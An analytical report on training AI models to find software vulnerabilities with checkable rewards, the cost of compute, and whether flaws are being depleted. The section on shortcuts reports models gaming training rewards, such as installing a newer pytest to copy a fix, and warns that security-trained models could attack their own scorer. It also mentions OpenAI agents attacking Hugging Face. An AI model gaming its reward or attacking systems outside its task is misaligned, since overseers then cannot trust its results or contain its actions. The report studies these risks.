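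This calculation assumes that security data behaves like text in general, which may be wrong. A thousand records of experts searching for vulnerabilities could easily be more useful for training than a million CVE entries, and scaling laws for average text would not show the difference.

### Training on bugs instead of text

The third premise, that nothing can replace human-made data, is the weakest. A model can learn from its own attempts if there is a reliable way to check which ones worked. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. In security, a program can often calculate the reward without human judgement.

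For the toy program with the eight-letter name buffer, the environment (everything the model needs to practise) contains the source code, a compiled copy with a sanitizer, and a note that the program writes past the end of the name buffer. The model types "Margaret", and nothing happens. It then types "Elizabeth", and the sanitizer reports a write past the end of the buffer. The checker gives the same name to the patched version, which rejects it without crashing, so the attempt earns a reward of 1. As in CyberGym, an input that also crashed the patched version would earn 0.

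Xiaomi trained its models on this kind of task but replaced the last check. *MiMo-V2.6* argues that comparing two versions is too error-prone. If the original patch was incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and earns no reward. Unrelated changes between the versions can also affect the result. Xiaomi's checker gives the reward only if the new crash matches the original sanitizer report in both the type of memory error and the place in the project's code where the crash occurred. The check is fast and always gives the same answer for the same report. It could reject an input that triggers the right flaw but crashes the program in a different function, although the task description names the target function.

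The model attempts each bug 16 times. Leaving aside some refinements, training then compares each attempt's reward R with the group's average R̄:

A = R − R̄

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success gets a value A of +0.75, and each failure gets −0.25. Training makes the text the model wrote in successful attempts more probable and the text from failed attempts less probable. This text includes the model's reasoning and debugger commands, so the model learns how to search rather than just memorising the final input.

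No human has to write a solution. The model can also train on the same old bug again, because an improved model makes different attempts, which provide new training text. Xiaomi used 1,568 tasks in each training step, and about 4% of its tasks were in cybersecurity. If each step had the same mix, it used about 63 bugs and 1,000 attempts at them. Thirty such steps would use around 1,900 of the tens of thousands of bugs available, or somewhat more including those the training system discards.

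Developers who run short of old bugs can make new ones. For example, they can delete a length check from a working program and keep the original as the patched version. They can also have a model write whole programs that contain flaws. The supply is practically unlimited, but deliberate flaws may be easier to spot or more alike than accidental ones.

Xiaomi already automates much of this for ordinary programming tasks. In one of its methods, agents pick a feature of an existing program, describe what it does and build an exercise around it, without needing a bug report. For web security, Dahiya and colleagues propose self-play on purpose-built applications. They trained their two specialised models on attack and defence records they had generated.

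### How much the training helps

The cleanest measurement of what security practice adds comes from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters. It scored 5.7% on a short version of Xiaomi's in-house test of reproducing old vulnerabilities. Xiaomi first trained it to imitate records of its own larger models doing programming, visual, general and security tasks, which raised the score to 31.3%. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 security environments then raised it to 47.0%. That last step added only security practice, which therefore accounts for the gain of nearly 16 points.

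However, the test bugs came from the same distribution as the training bugs, so a model could gain 16 points on this test and be no better at finding, say, a flaw in a login page.

Xiaomi's large models give some idea of how far the skill carries over. MiMo-V2.5-Pro is the previous generation, and V2.6-Flash is the smaller of the two new models. SEC Bench Pro tests whether models can reproduce complex vulnerabilities from bug reports. All scores are percentages from *MiMo-V2.6*.

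| Test | V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Flash | V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – |
| SEC Bench Pro | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

Xiaomi's two new models score about the same on CyberGym, which tests almost exactly what Xiaomi trained them to do. CyberGym's test problems use vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, so some may have been in the training data. On ExploitGym, where a model has to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit, the larger model scores three times as high as the smaller one. Both models learned from broadly the same security tasks, so the difference probably comes from the larger model's greater general ability.

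This supports a compromise between Anthropic's account and the data argument. Practice on old bugs can quickly bring even a modest model close to the maximum score on the task it practises, but performance on harder, less familiar tasks still depends on the model's overall capability. The jump from V2.5 to V2.6 doesn't isolate the effect of the security practice, because Xiaomi also changed much of the rest of the training.

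Other groups have applied checkable rewards to different security tasks. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) uses code-breaking puzzles from hacking competitions, and *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) covers privilege escalation on Linux, in which a user with limited rights gains control of the machine.

### Flaws that no program can check

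Sanitizers are very reliable at identifying memory errors. All 112 Firefox bugs that Carlini and colleagues reported after testing Opus 4.6 turned out to be real. But sanitizers can't detect logic flaws, such as one that lets a customer use the same discount code twice in an online shop.

A program can check some of these cases if a person writes down the rule first. To test whether users can read each other's files, developers can put a secret in one account and reward the model if it retrieves the secret while logged in to another. Dahiya and colleagues built a system with automatic checks that compare a web application's responses. They say the way these checks are built rules out false positives, but they also report a false positive rate of under 20% for the system. Business rules are even harder to check because they differ between applications, so someone has to write them out for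 each one.

Some researchers reward a model for correctly judging whether a function is vulnerable, instead of for causing a crash. They check its answers against a database of known flaws. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) tested this approach on pairs of functions, one flawed and one patched. A model rewarded only for correct verdicts came to answer "vulnerable" too often. It gave that answer for both functions in 31.7% of pairs and got both right in only 27.7%.

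The paper's alternative reward also requires the model to cite the code that supports its verdict, and a program checks the citations against a map of how the code fits together. With this reward, the model called both functions vulnerable in 19.0% of pairs and judged both correctly in 37.8%, which is an improvement, but it still got most pairs wrong.

Another option is to have a second model grade the reasoning. *From SFT to RL* (2026) argues that this is more robust than grading the answer alone, since a model can correctly guess a common type of flaw for the wrong reasons. Xiaomi rejected model judges for its security rewards because their verdicts on the same input varied between runs. *From SFT to RL* gives the judge separate criteria for each example to make its verdicts more consistent. Model judges allow training on more kinds of flaws, but their grading errors also affect what the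 model learns.

The lack of a perfect check may matter less if skills transfer between kinds of flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, again without explicit training in security, found ways to log in without a password and ways for people who had not logged in to give themselves administrator rights. Outsiders could not examine these examples because none of the web flaws Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers had a patch at that point. If the reports are accurate, a model can learn to find flaws that no program could have rewarded it for finding.

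### Shortcuts and costs

A model in training learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the developers intended. Xiaomi documented many cases of this in its programming tasks. In one, the model had to fix a bug in pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. It installed a newer release of pytest and read the fix there. Training would have taught the model to look up answers instead of repairing code.

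Xiaomi blocked internet access, deleted leftover files that revealed solutions, and had a separate agent search each environment for remaining loopholes. The agent kept finding new ones after repairs, so Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent found no more. In the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. That figure excludes any cheating the auditors missed. Security training probably makes cheating harder to prevent, because a model that practises breaking into software also learns the skills to attack the program that scores it.

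The environments also cost money. They have to contain old code that still compiles and the right versions of its dependencies. Running the attempts is more expensive than checking them. The reinforcement learning run for MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost $2.6 million across all subjects. A 4% share for security would be roughly $100,000, although the cost of an attempt varies enormously between tasks. This excludes engineers' salaries and failed experiments, but it is still a small amount for a large AI company.

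### When success is too rare or too common

The hardest limit to get around is that a model can't learn from a task on which it never succeeds. If every attempt on a bug fails, the rewards and their average are all zero, so the difference A is zero for each attempt. Xiaomi's training system discards such groups of attempts.

The formula for repeated attempts from the section on scoring, 1 − (1 − p)^k, shows how often this happens. With 64 attempts, the chance of any reward is 6% at a success rate of 0.1% and 96% at a success rate of 5%. With Xiaomi's 16 attempts, the chances are 1.6% and 56%. A modest improvement in the model's starting ability can therefore make a task useful for training when it would otherwise rarely produce a reward. A model with a success rate of 0.1% needs 693 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. At Xiaomi's average of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per attempt,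 that is roughly 75 to 105 million tokens, perhaps for a single useful example.

Developers have several ways to raise the starting rate. Xiaomi had its small model imitate successful records before any reinforcement learning. *Graph Is the Verifier* does something similar with records from a stronger model that received hints. *Minerva* (2026), which trains models to analyse cyber threat reports, shows the model the correct answer to a hard question and has it write an explanation, then filters these explanations and trains the model to produce them without seeing the answer.

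All these methods need a stronger model, a known answer or a good hint, and none of those exists for flaws that neither people nor models can find yet. The first successes on such flaws may come only from general improvements in reasoning and programming, after which practice can make successes more frequent. This is another reason to expect general ability and security training to reinforce each other.

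Tasks can also become too easy. If all 16 attempts succeed, every reward again equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. If the model reproduces a bug 95% of the time, all 16 attempts succeed about 44% of the time. At 99%, that rises to about 85%. Both of Xiaomi's new models score around 95% on CyberGym, so many old bugs of similar difficulty are probably close to useless for training them further. Useful training data can therefore run out while tens of thousands of bugs remain on the list.

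The remedy is harder tasks with checks that still work. Exploitation provides some of these tasks, because a program can plant a secret and check whether the model retrieves it. ExploitGym works this way, although it also needs a model to judge whether the attempt used the intended flaw. Discovery provides even more, because a sanitizer can confirm a flaw that nobody knew about. In one of Anthropic's tests, models got a single attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused crashes in the two mildest grades at around 4% of the entry points, and Carlini and colleagues report 595 such crashes for Mythos Preview, or 8.5%.

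Those rates are high enough for a model to learn from. If every entry point were equally easy, 16 attempts on each would produce at least one crash about half the time at a 4% success rate, and about three quarters of the time at 8.5%. Successes actually cluster on the easier entry points, so the share that is useful for training would be smaller. But a developer could still train on current software this way, without any list of old bugs, as long as the model sometimes finds flaws in it.

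## How far computing power and money carry the gains

Training on bugs instead of text replaces scarce data with computing time, which costs money. A company that wants to find more vulnerabilities can spend that money on training a stronger model, letting an existing model work longer on each attempt, or running many separate attempts. The developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. Longer and repeated attempts cost more each time, but anyone with access to the model can pay for them.

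### Many attempts and a good check

Suppose an attempt costs $5 and finds a certain flaw 2% of the time. By the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that 100 independent attempts find it at least once is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

and the search costs $500. If the flaw corrupts memory, a sanitizer picks out the two or so successful attempts for almost nothing. If it is a logic flaw, all 100 attempts may end in a plausible report, and a person has to read them. At an hour per report and $100 an hour, the reading costs $10,000, twenty times as much as the search.

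An imperfect check becomes less useful as flaws get harder to find. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts, the search above produces about two real finds and five false ones. If the model finds a flaw only 0.2% of the time, it needs 1,000 attempts for the same 87% chance of success, and those attempts produce about two real finds and 50 false ones.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models gain from having their answers checked on tests outside security. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, letting models submit further answers raised their score by 25 points if they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points if they weren't. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, the gains were 16 and 13 points, and on three other tests the difference between having and not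 having a check wasn't statistically significant. These figures probably understate the value of a check, because models got credit if any of their submitted answers was right, while a user without a check would have to choose one.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but they all come from the same model. If it misunderstands a file format, it will probably do so again on the next attempt. In the SWE-Bench Pro runs where models learned that their answers were wrong, 99% of the failures ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. When McFadyen and colleagues replaced one long attempt with ten fresh ones that shared the same total budget, the average success rate rose only from 67% to 70%.

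Even fully independent attempts bring diminishing returns when flaws differ in difficulty. If a model finds five flaws in 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of its attempts, respectively, then ten attempts at each flaw will find 0.8 flaws on average, 100 will find 1.7, and 1,000 will find 2.7. Each extra flaw takes about ten times as many attempts as the one before. If the two hardest flaws instead required an idea that the model never produces, it would find at most three, whatever the budget.

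*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the quality of solutions, which it measures on the Elo scale used in chess. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Making ten times as many independent attempts adds exactly 400 points, because if 110 attempts are each equally likely to be the best, the best one is ten times as likely to be in a batch of 100 as in a batch of 10. The four agent systems in the paper kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but past a certain budget they gained less from continuing a session than they would have from starting a new one.

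### Longer attempts

Long attacks need many tokens per attempt to succeed. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, requires a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If 100 million tokens had been split into ten attempts, all ten would therefore probably have failed. Recent models also benefit less from splitting on other tasks. On TerminalBench, where models work by typing commands, ten short attempts beat one long attempt on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts.

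AISI expected budgets above 100 million tokens to bring further gains on its networks, but McFadyen and colleagues found more mixed results. They count a model as levelling off if its latest gains are less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off at a low score, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top, with few steps left to gain. On AISI's smaller, self-contained tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

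Giving a good enough model more tokens can improve its results by as much as a year of progress would. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthens the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, though the 14-hour figure is rough because it is longer than any task in the suite. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models would need about 13 months to improve that much at the smaller budget. Progress over the past year also looks about 60% faster at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

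But longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, the tokens used by the cheapest successful run grow roughly as

tokens ∝ t^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

where t is the time an expert would need. A task that is ten times as long takes five to ten times as many tokens. An hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long one takes billions. If time horizons keep growing sixfold a year, the tokens needed for the longest solvable tasks will grow three- to sixfold. The bill for such a task will rise unless tokens get cheaper or models need fewer of them.

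The cost adds up fastest when nobody knows where the flaw is. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85. At that price, one run on each of the 7,000 entry points in Anthropic's test would cost about $600,000.

### The price of a fixed find

Testing successive models on the same flaw can show whether costs are falling. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* uses a critical flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Xint, which sells AI vulnerability discovery, says the flaw wasn't in the training data of the seven models it tested. In an early test, the best model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. Xint describes the flaw as out of reach in May 2026, but a model found it for $43 in July, and another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24 in September.

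This shows that an ordinary customer could find at least one critical flaw for about $4, but it doesn't establish how fast costs fall in general. The average cost of finding a flaw is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. If the September model found the flaw in only one run out of ten, its average cost would be $42, almost the same as in July. Xint also chose the flaw and has a commercial interest in showing a large fall in cost.

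People also often compare searches of the same program. The newsletter AI Central reports that the startup depthfirst found 21 flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for about $1,000, while finding a 16-year-old flaw there with Mythos Preview had cost roughly ten times as much. But the flaws were different, and the companies supplied the figures themselves.

AISI's cost figures are more independent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares older closed models with two newer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The comparison includes only tasks that both models in a pair solve every time. AISI also calculated the cost of breaking into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the median cost of a successful run for each model.

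| Source | What stays fixed | Earlier cost | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xint | One V8 flaw | $43 (July 2026) | $4.24 (September 2026) |
| AISI | Tasks both models always solve | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| AISI | Tasks both models always solve | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI, in Mathur | Breaking into Zero Energy | $429 (GPT-6 Astra) | $168 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

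All of these costs fell, but by very different amounts. The 45-fold drop with DeepSeek V4-Pro applies only to tasks the model can do, and it got less far than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. The drop reflects DeepSeek's low prices as well as any technical improvement.

Price cuts also complicate the Zero Energy comparison. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model's tokens cost 20% less than its predecessor's, and cached input (text the model has already processed and reuses) costs 60% less. A median run lasts about 15 hours, so the agent probably reuses a lot of text. If AISI used list prices, the price cuts alone would have lowered the $429 to between $172 and $343. At unchanged prices, the new model might therefore have cost half as much as its predecessor, or nearly the same.

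Irregular avoided this problem by assuming the same token price for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Successful runs were still substantially cheaper with GPT-6 Astra, so at least some of the savings come from better models. Outside security, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beats its predecessor on some professional and scientific tests at less than a third of the cost. The Albanian news report *Testet e pavarura* cites smaller savings from two independent testing firms, whose own tasks became 36% and about 50% cheaper.

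### Chips and general training

Cheaper attempts can't replace better training indefinitely. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so no price cut would have made its attempts worthwhile. Specialised security models also depend on general ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber as a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra training for security work. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. If general training slowed, security training would lose the stronger starting point each new general model provides.

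A shortage of chips is one possible reason for such a slowdown. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Ten times as much computing in the same time would take a million chips, unless the chips or training methods improved. The same chips can't train a new model and serve customers at once. However, OpenAI cut its prices in November, which it would have had less reason to do if it were severely short of chips. This is weak evidence against a severe shortage, because OpenAI also faced a cheaper competitor from Google.

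### What OpenAI's pauses show

Developers can also choose to pause training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while continuing smaller ones. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote that progress had become extremely rapid and that the company needed to meet the right safety standards for it (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model*, 2026).

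OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but paused training again later that month. It also withdrew the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security worries, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. Meanwhile, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on a general index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

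OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *Testet e pavarura* reports that the model could run code of its choice at a rate of 53.5% on an internal version of ExploitBench, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had previously reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which must have been on a different measure.

OpenAI was able to pause some of its training twice, skip a release and still have a more capable model on sale by November. This doesn't show that the pauses had no effect, because nobody knows how good GPT-6.2 Astra would have been without them, or how much of its training took place before or between them. The effect of a short pause would also be too small to detect. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, losing two weeks leaves a model with a horizon about 7% shorter than it would otherwise have had, and AISI's tasks can't measure the newest models nearly that precisely.

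Some of the effects last longer than the pause. OpenAI said its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research, and Help Net Security reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. On a fixed budget, that leaves about 17% fewer tokens for the models' own work. The loss is small compared with the several-fold increase in tokens needed for a noticeable gain, but it recurs in every monitored run.

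A longer pause would be easier to detect. At the same doubling time, six months without progress would leave the horizon at about 41% of the length it would otherwise have reached. This assumes every leading developer stops, and others could still catch up during the pause. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones.

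## Whether software will run out of flaws to find

A bigger budget buys more searching, but a search can only find flaws that are in the code. If maintainers patch flaws faster than programmers add new ones, later searches have fewer left to find. The yield, or number of confirmed flaws found for a given budget, can then fall even as models improve.

### How yield can fall while models improve

Suppose a program has 200 flaws, and a model with a budget of $10,000 has a 30% chance of finding each one. It finds about 60, and the maintainers fix them all. A year later, a better model with a 40% chance per flaw searches the same program on the same budget. Only 140 flaws are left, so it finds about 56, fewer than the first model found, although it is a third more likely to find any given flaw. It would have found about 80 in an identical program that nobody had searched.

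The expected yield on a fixed budget is

yield = p × S

where S is the number of flaws in the code and p is the chance of finding each one. A yield figure alone can't separate the two. S also depends on who is searching, because a flaw that one model has no chance of finding may be within reach of its successor. The same program can be nearly empty for one model and well stocked for the next.

New code keeps adding flaws. If programmers introduce 20 a year, and a yearly search removes a fixed share of those present, the total levels off once each search removes as many as programmers add. With a model that finds 40% of the flaws, there are eventually 50 before each search and 30 after it, compared with 25 and 5 for a model that finds 80%. Both models then find 20 a year. After enough years, the number found mostly reflects how often programmers make mistakes, and the better model's advantage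 shows only in how many flaws remain.

### Evidence from before AI

Security researchers were already arguing about depletion in the early 2000s. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used a US government database of vulnerabilities as it stood in May 2003. If searching uses up the flaws in a release, the rate of discovery should decay roughly as

rate = N × b × e^(−bt)

where N is the total number of flaws, t is the time since release, and b describes how quickly people find them. Rescorla tried to fit this curve to four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, with 111 known vulnerabilities, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106. None of them showed a significant decline, and the fit for Windows failed altogether. He also grouped 1,391 flaws by the date they entered the code. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline.

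Rescorla chose assumptions that favoured depletion where he could, which makes the result more striking. But the data were too noisy to distinguish a constant rate from a slow decline.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter objected that his database didn't reliably record when a flaw had entered the code. They instead traced each flaw by hand through the change history of OpenBSD, covering fifteen versions over 7.5 years. They focused on flaws already present at the start. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. Using a model fitted to the intervals between reports, they estimated that 67.6% of these flaws had been found by the end.

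This depletion was slow, since finding the first half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment had earlier estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set. But the general finding has held up. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became more secure. They did not find that today's developers necessarily write safer code.

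The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found was also in OpenBSD. It entered the code in about 1999, near the start of Ozment and Schechter's period, and survived that period and two more decades of searching. The supply of flaws that people could find had been shrinking, but a model could find some that they had missed. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, caution against reading much into a flaw's age, because an old flaw may have been easy to find in code that few people checked, and somebody may have known about it privately.

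Ozment and Schechter acknowledge a bigger problem, that they had no measure of how hard people were looking. A falling count could mean fewer flaws or fewer searchers. At OpenSSL, an encryption library, the count rose after researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) describes how the project had tripled its monthly code changes and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. Its earlier low count probably reflected a lack of searching. In *Software Security Economics* (2012), Neuhaus and Plattner found a similar link at Mozilla and Apache Tomcat, where the number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More fixes also need more people, so this doesn't show which caused which.

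The evidence from fuzzing is clearer because researchers can measure the effort exactly. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. They calculated the effect of extra machines by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines, so a crash after one hour on one machine counted as a crash after 15 minutes on four. Twice as many machines would find the same flaws in half the time. But finding each additional flaw within a fixed time would require multiplying the number of machines by some factor, perhaps two.

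In one example, Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it finds nothing new for a month. It then uses 2.5 million machines, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month, because flaws differ enormously in difficulty and the easy ones are found first. This favors whoever searches first, since anyone who comes later with the same tool needs far more machines for each find.

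The rule applies to a fuzzer that stays the same. Extra machines let it try more inputs but don't make each input more likely to reach a difficult flaw, as a better model does. Böhme and Falk's result therefore suggests diminishing returns from running any one model more, but it doesn't show that a series of improving models will face the same limit.

### Two ways to estimate what is left

Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but researchers can estimate their number from two searches of the same program. Biologists use the same methods to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

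The overlap method compares two independent searches of the same unpatched code. Suppose one search finds 60 flaws, another finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. The first search had found 12 of the second search's 40, or 30%. If that share is typical, its 60 finds are 30% of the total, so the program has about 200 flaws. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the two numbers of finds and m is the number in common. Together, the searches found 88 different flaws, which leaves about 112.

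The estimate is too low when some flaws are harder to find than others. For example, a program might have 100 easy flaws, each of which a search has a 50% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Two searches would find about 60 flaws each (50 easy and 10 hard). They would share about 25 easy flaws and one hard one, so the formula would give 60 × 60 / 26, or about 138, although the true number is 200. If neither search could find any of the hard flaws, the estimate would be about 100 and would leave out all the hard ones. Two runs of the same model are especially likely to produce this error, since they tend to find and miss the same flaws. If the searches cover different parts of the program, they share few finds and the estimate is too high.

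The removal method uses one search after another. Maintainers fix everything from the first search, and the same model then searches again with the same budget. If each search finds the same share p of the flaws present, then n₁ = pN and n₂ = p(N − n₁). Solving for N gives

N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

If the first search finds 100 flaws and the second finds 80, the estimate is that the program started with about 500. If the second finds 95 instead, the estimate quadruples to 2,000. Luck alone can easily change such counts by eight or ten, so the method becomes precise only when the second search finds far fewer flaws than the first, which happens after much of the total has already been found.

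Unequal difficulty biases this method in the same way. In the example with easy and hard flaws, the first search finds 60 and the second finds 34, which again gives an estimate of 138. The method also fails if the model changes between searches. If a better model finds 110 flaws after its predecessor found 100, the formula gives a negative estimate.

People reported 58 flaws in OpenBSD in the first half of the study period and 28 in the second, which suggests an original total of about 112, of which they had found roughly three quarters. Ozment and Schechter's model implies a total of about 129. But their margin of error for the second half runs up to 38 reports, and with 38 the removal formula would give a total of 168. The estimates of 112 and 129 also assume that people searched equally hard in both halves.

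### The flood of 2026

The number of new entries in the CVE catalogue rose steeply in 2026. If software in general were running short of flaws, that number should eventually fall. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* report the group's monthly figures. WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's site, counts the flaws in Microsoft's monthly patches.

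| What was counted | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new CVEs in a month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) | Help Net Security |
| Flaws that Google rates high-risk | 131 (January 2026) | 350 (August 2026) | ITPro |
| High and critical CVEs at 21 organisations | 2025 average | 142% higher in April 2026, 262% higher in May | Epoch AI |
| Flaws in Microsoft's monthly patches | 169 (April 2026) | 622 (July 2026) | WeLiveSecurity |

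The real increase may be smaller than the Microsoft row shows. Only 208 of the 571 flaws in June's patches were Microsoft's own, and the April figure may not include other companies' flaws in the same way.

The increase seems to have continued into the autumn. In November, *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) relayed a comment on X that the year was on course for about 100,000 new flaws. The comment gives no source, but the number is plausible. The year's total would be about 106,000 if the monthly count rose steadily from January to August and then stayed at August's level.

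These counts miss some of what AI finds. CVE entries have no standard label for AI discoveries, and cloud providers often fix flaws in their own services without requesting an entry. Of the flaws that Google could attribute to AI, 50% allowed an attacker to run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. The AI-found flaws also included a much smaller share of low-risk ones. This suggests that AI hasn't run out of serious flaws to find, though Google's researchers think the difference largely reflects people pointing their agents mostly at sensitive infrastructure.

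### Better models or more searching

Project Glasswing gave Anthropic's partners both Mythos Preview and the credits to run it, so the jump at the 21 organisations could have come from either. In the yield formula, the model raised p for a given budget, and the credits paid for more attempts and for searches of code nobody had checked before.

The best-known evidence against a big improvement in Mythos Preview comes from curl, where the model found only one flaw, of low severity. Its four other reports were false alarms. The maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. That is reasonable, but curl is a poor place to compare models because, if few flaws remain, even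 a much better model will find few.

Epoch AI also mentions a claim by AISLE, a security startup, that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it. Pesoli and colleagues point out that once somebody knows the affected component or the type of mistake, most of the search is over. A fair comparison would have to include the failed runs on code that had no flaws to find.

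A keynote at the Black Hat security conference in August gives stronger evidence that effort matters. WeLiveSecurity reports that Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University and his students searched the Linux kernel with older GPT models. They compared their results with the 479 kernel flaws that a newspaper had credited to Mythos. The older models found about 300 flaws. They found about 600 with workflows similar to those used with Mythos, and about 1,000 after training on the properties of known vulnerabilities. Better organisation and extra training therefore more than tripled the number without a new generation of general models.

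The comparison with Mythos itself is weaker, because the two teams may have spent very different amounts and applied different standards for what counts as a flaw. The team also found flaws faster than it could research and report them, so maintainers can't have confirmed all 1,000. The number of flaws that both teams found would be more informative than either total. If 400 of Mythos's 479 were also among the team's 1,000, the overlap formula would give an estimate of about 1,200 flaws in the kernel, most of them already found by the two teams, compared with about 9,600 if only 50 were.

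Tests that keep effort roughly constant do show that the models have improved. In Anthropic's test of 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview caused about twice as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6. In May, published high and critical flaws at the 21 organisations were 3.6 times the 2025 average. If the better model doubled the yield there too, more searching would account for the remaining factor of about 1.7 or 1.8. This split is only a rough guess, because crashes in a test are a poor substitute for serious vulnerabilities, but it shows that better models and more searching could each explain part of the jump.

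Part of the improvement may also be in how models assess possible flaws after finding them. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery are that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. A maintainer can then confirm more real flaws in the same time, even if the model finds no more of them than its predecessor did.

### When patching sets the limit

The number of remaining flaws falls when maintainers fix them, and each step from the model's report to the fix takes human time. In a search of Firefox, Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic reported 112 real bugs. Of these, 22 were security vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity. That is about five reports for each vulnerability and eight for each high-severity one.

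Pesoli and colleagues express the cost of one accepted fix as

cost per fix = (G + V + R + T) / (n × s)

where G is the cost of generating reports, V of checking them, R of preparing patches and tests, and T of the maintainers' own review and release work. The bottom line is the number of reports n times the share s that maintainers accept as vulnerabilities.

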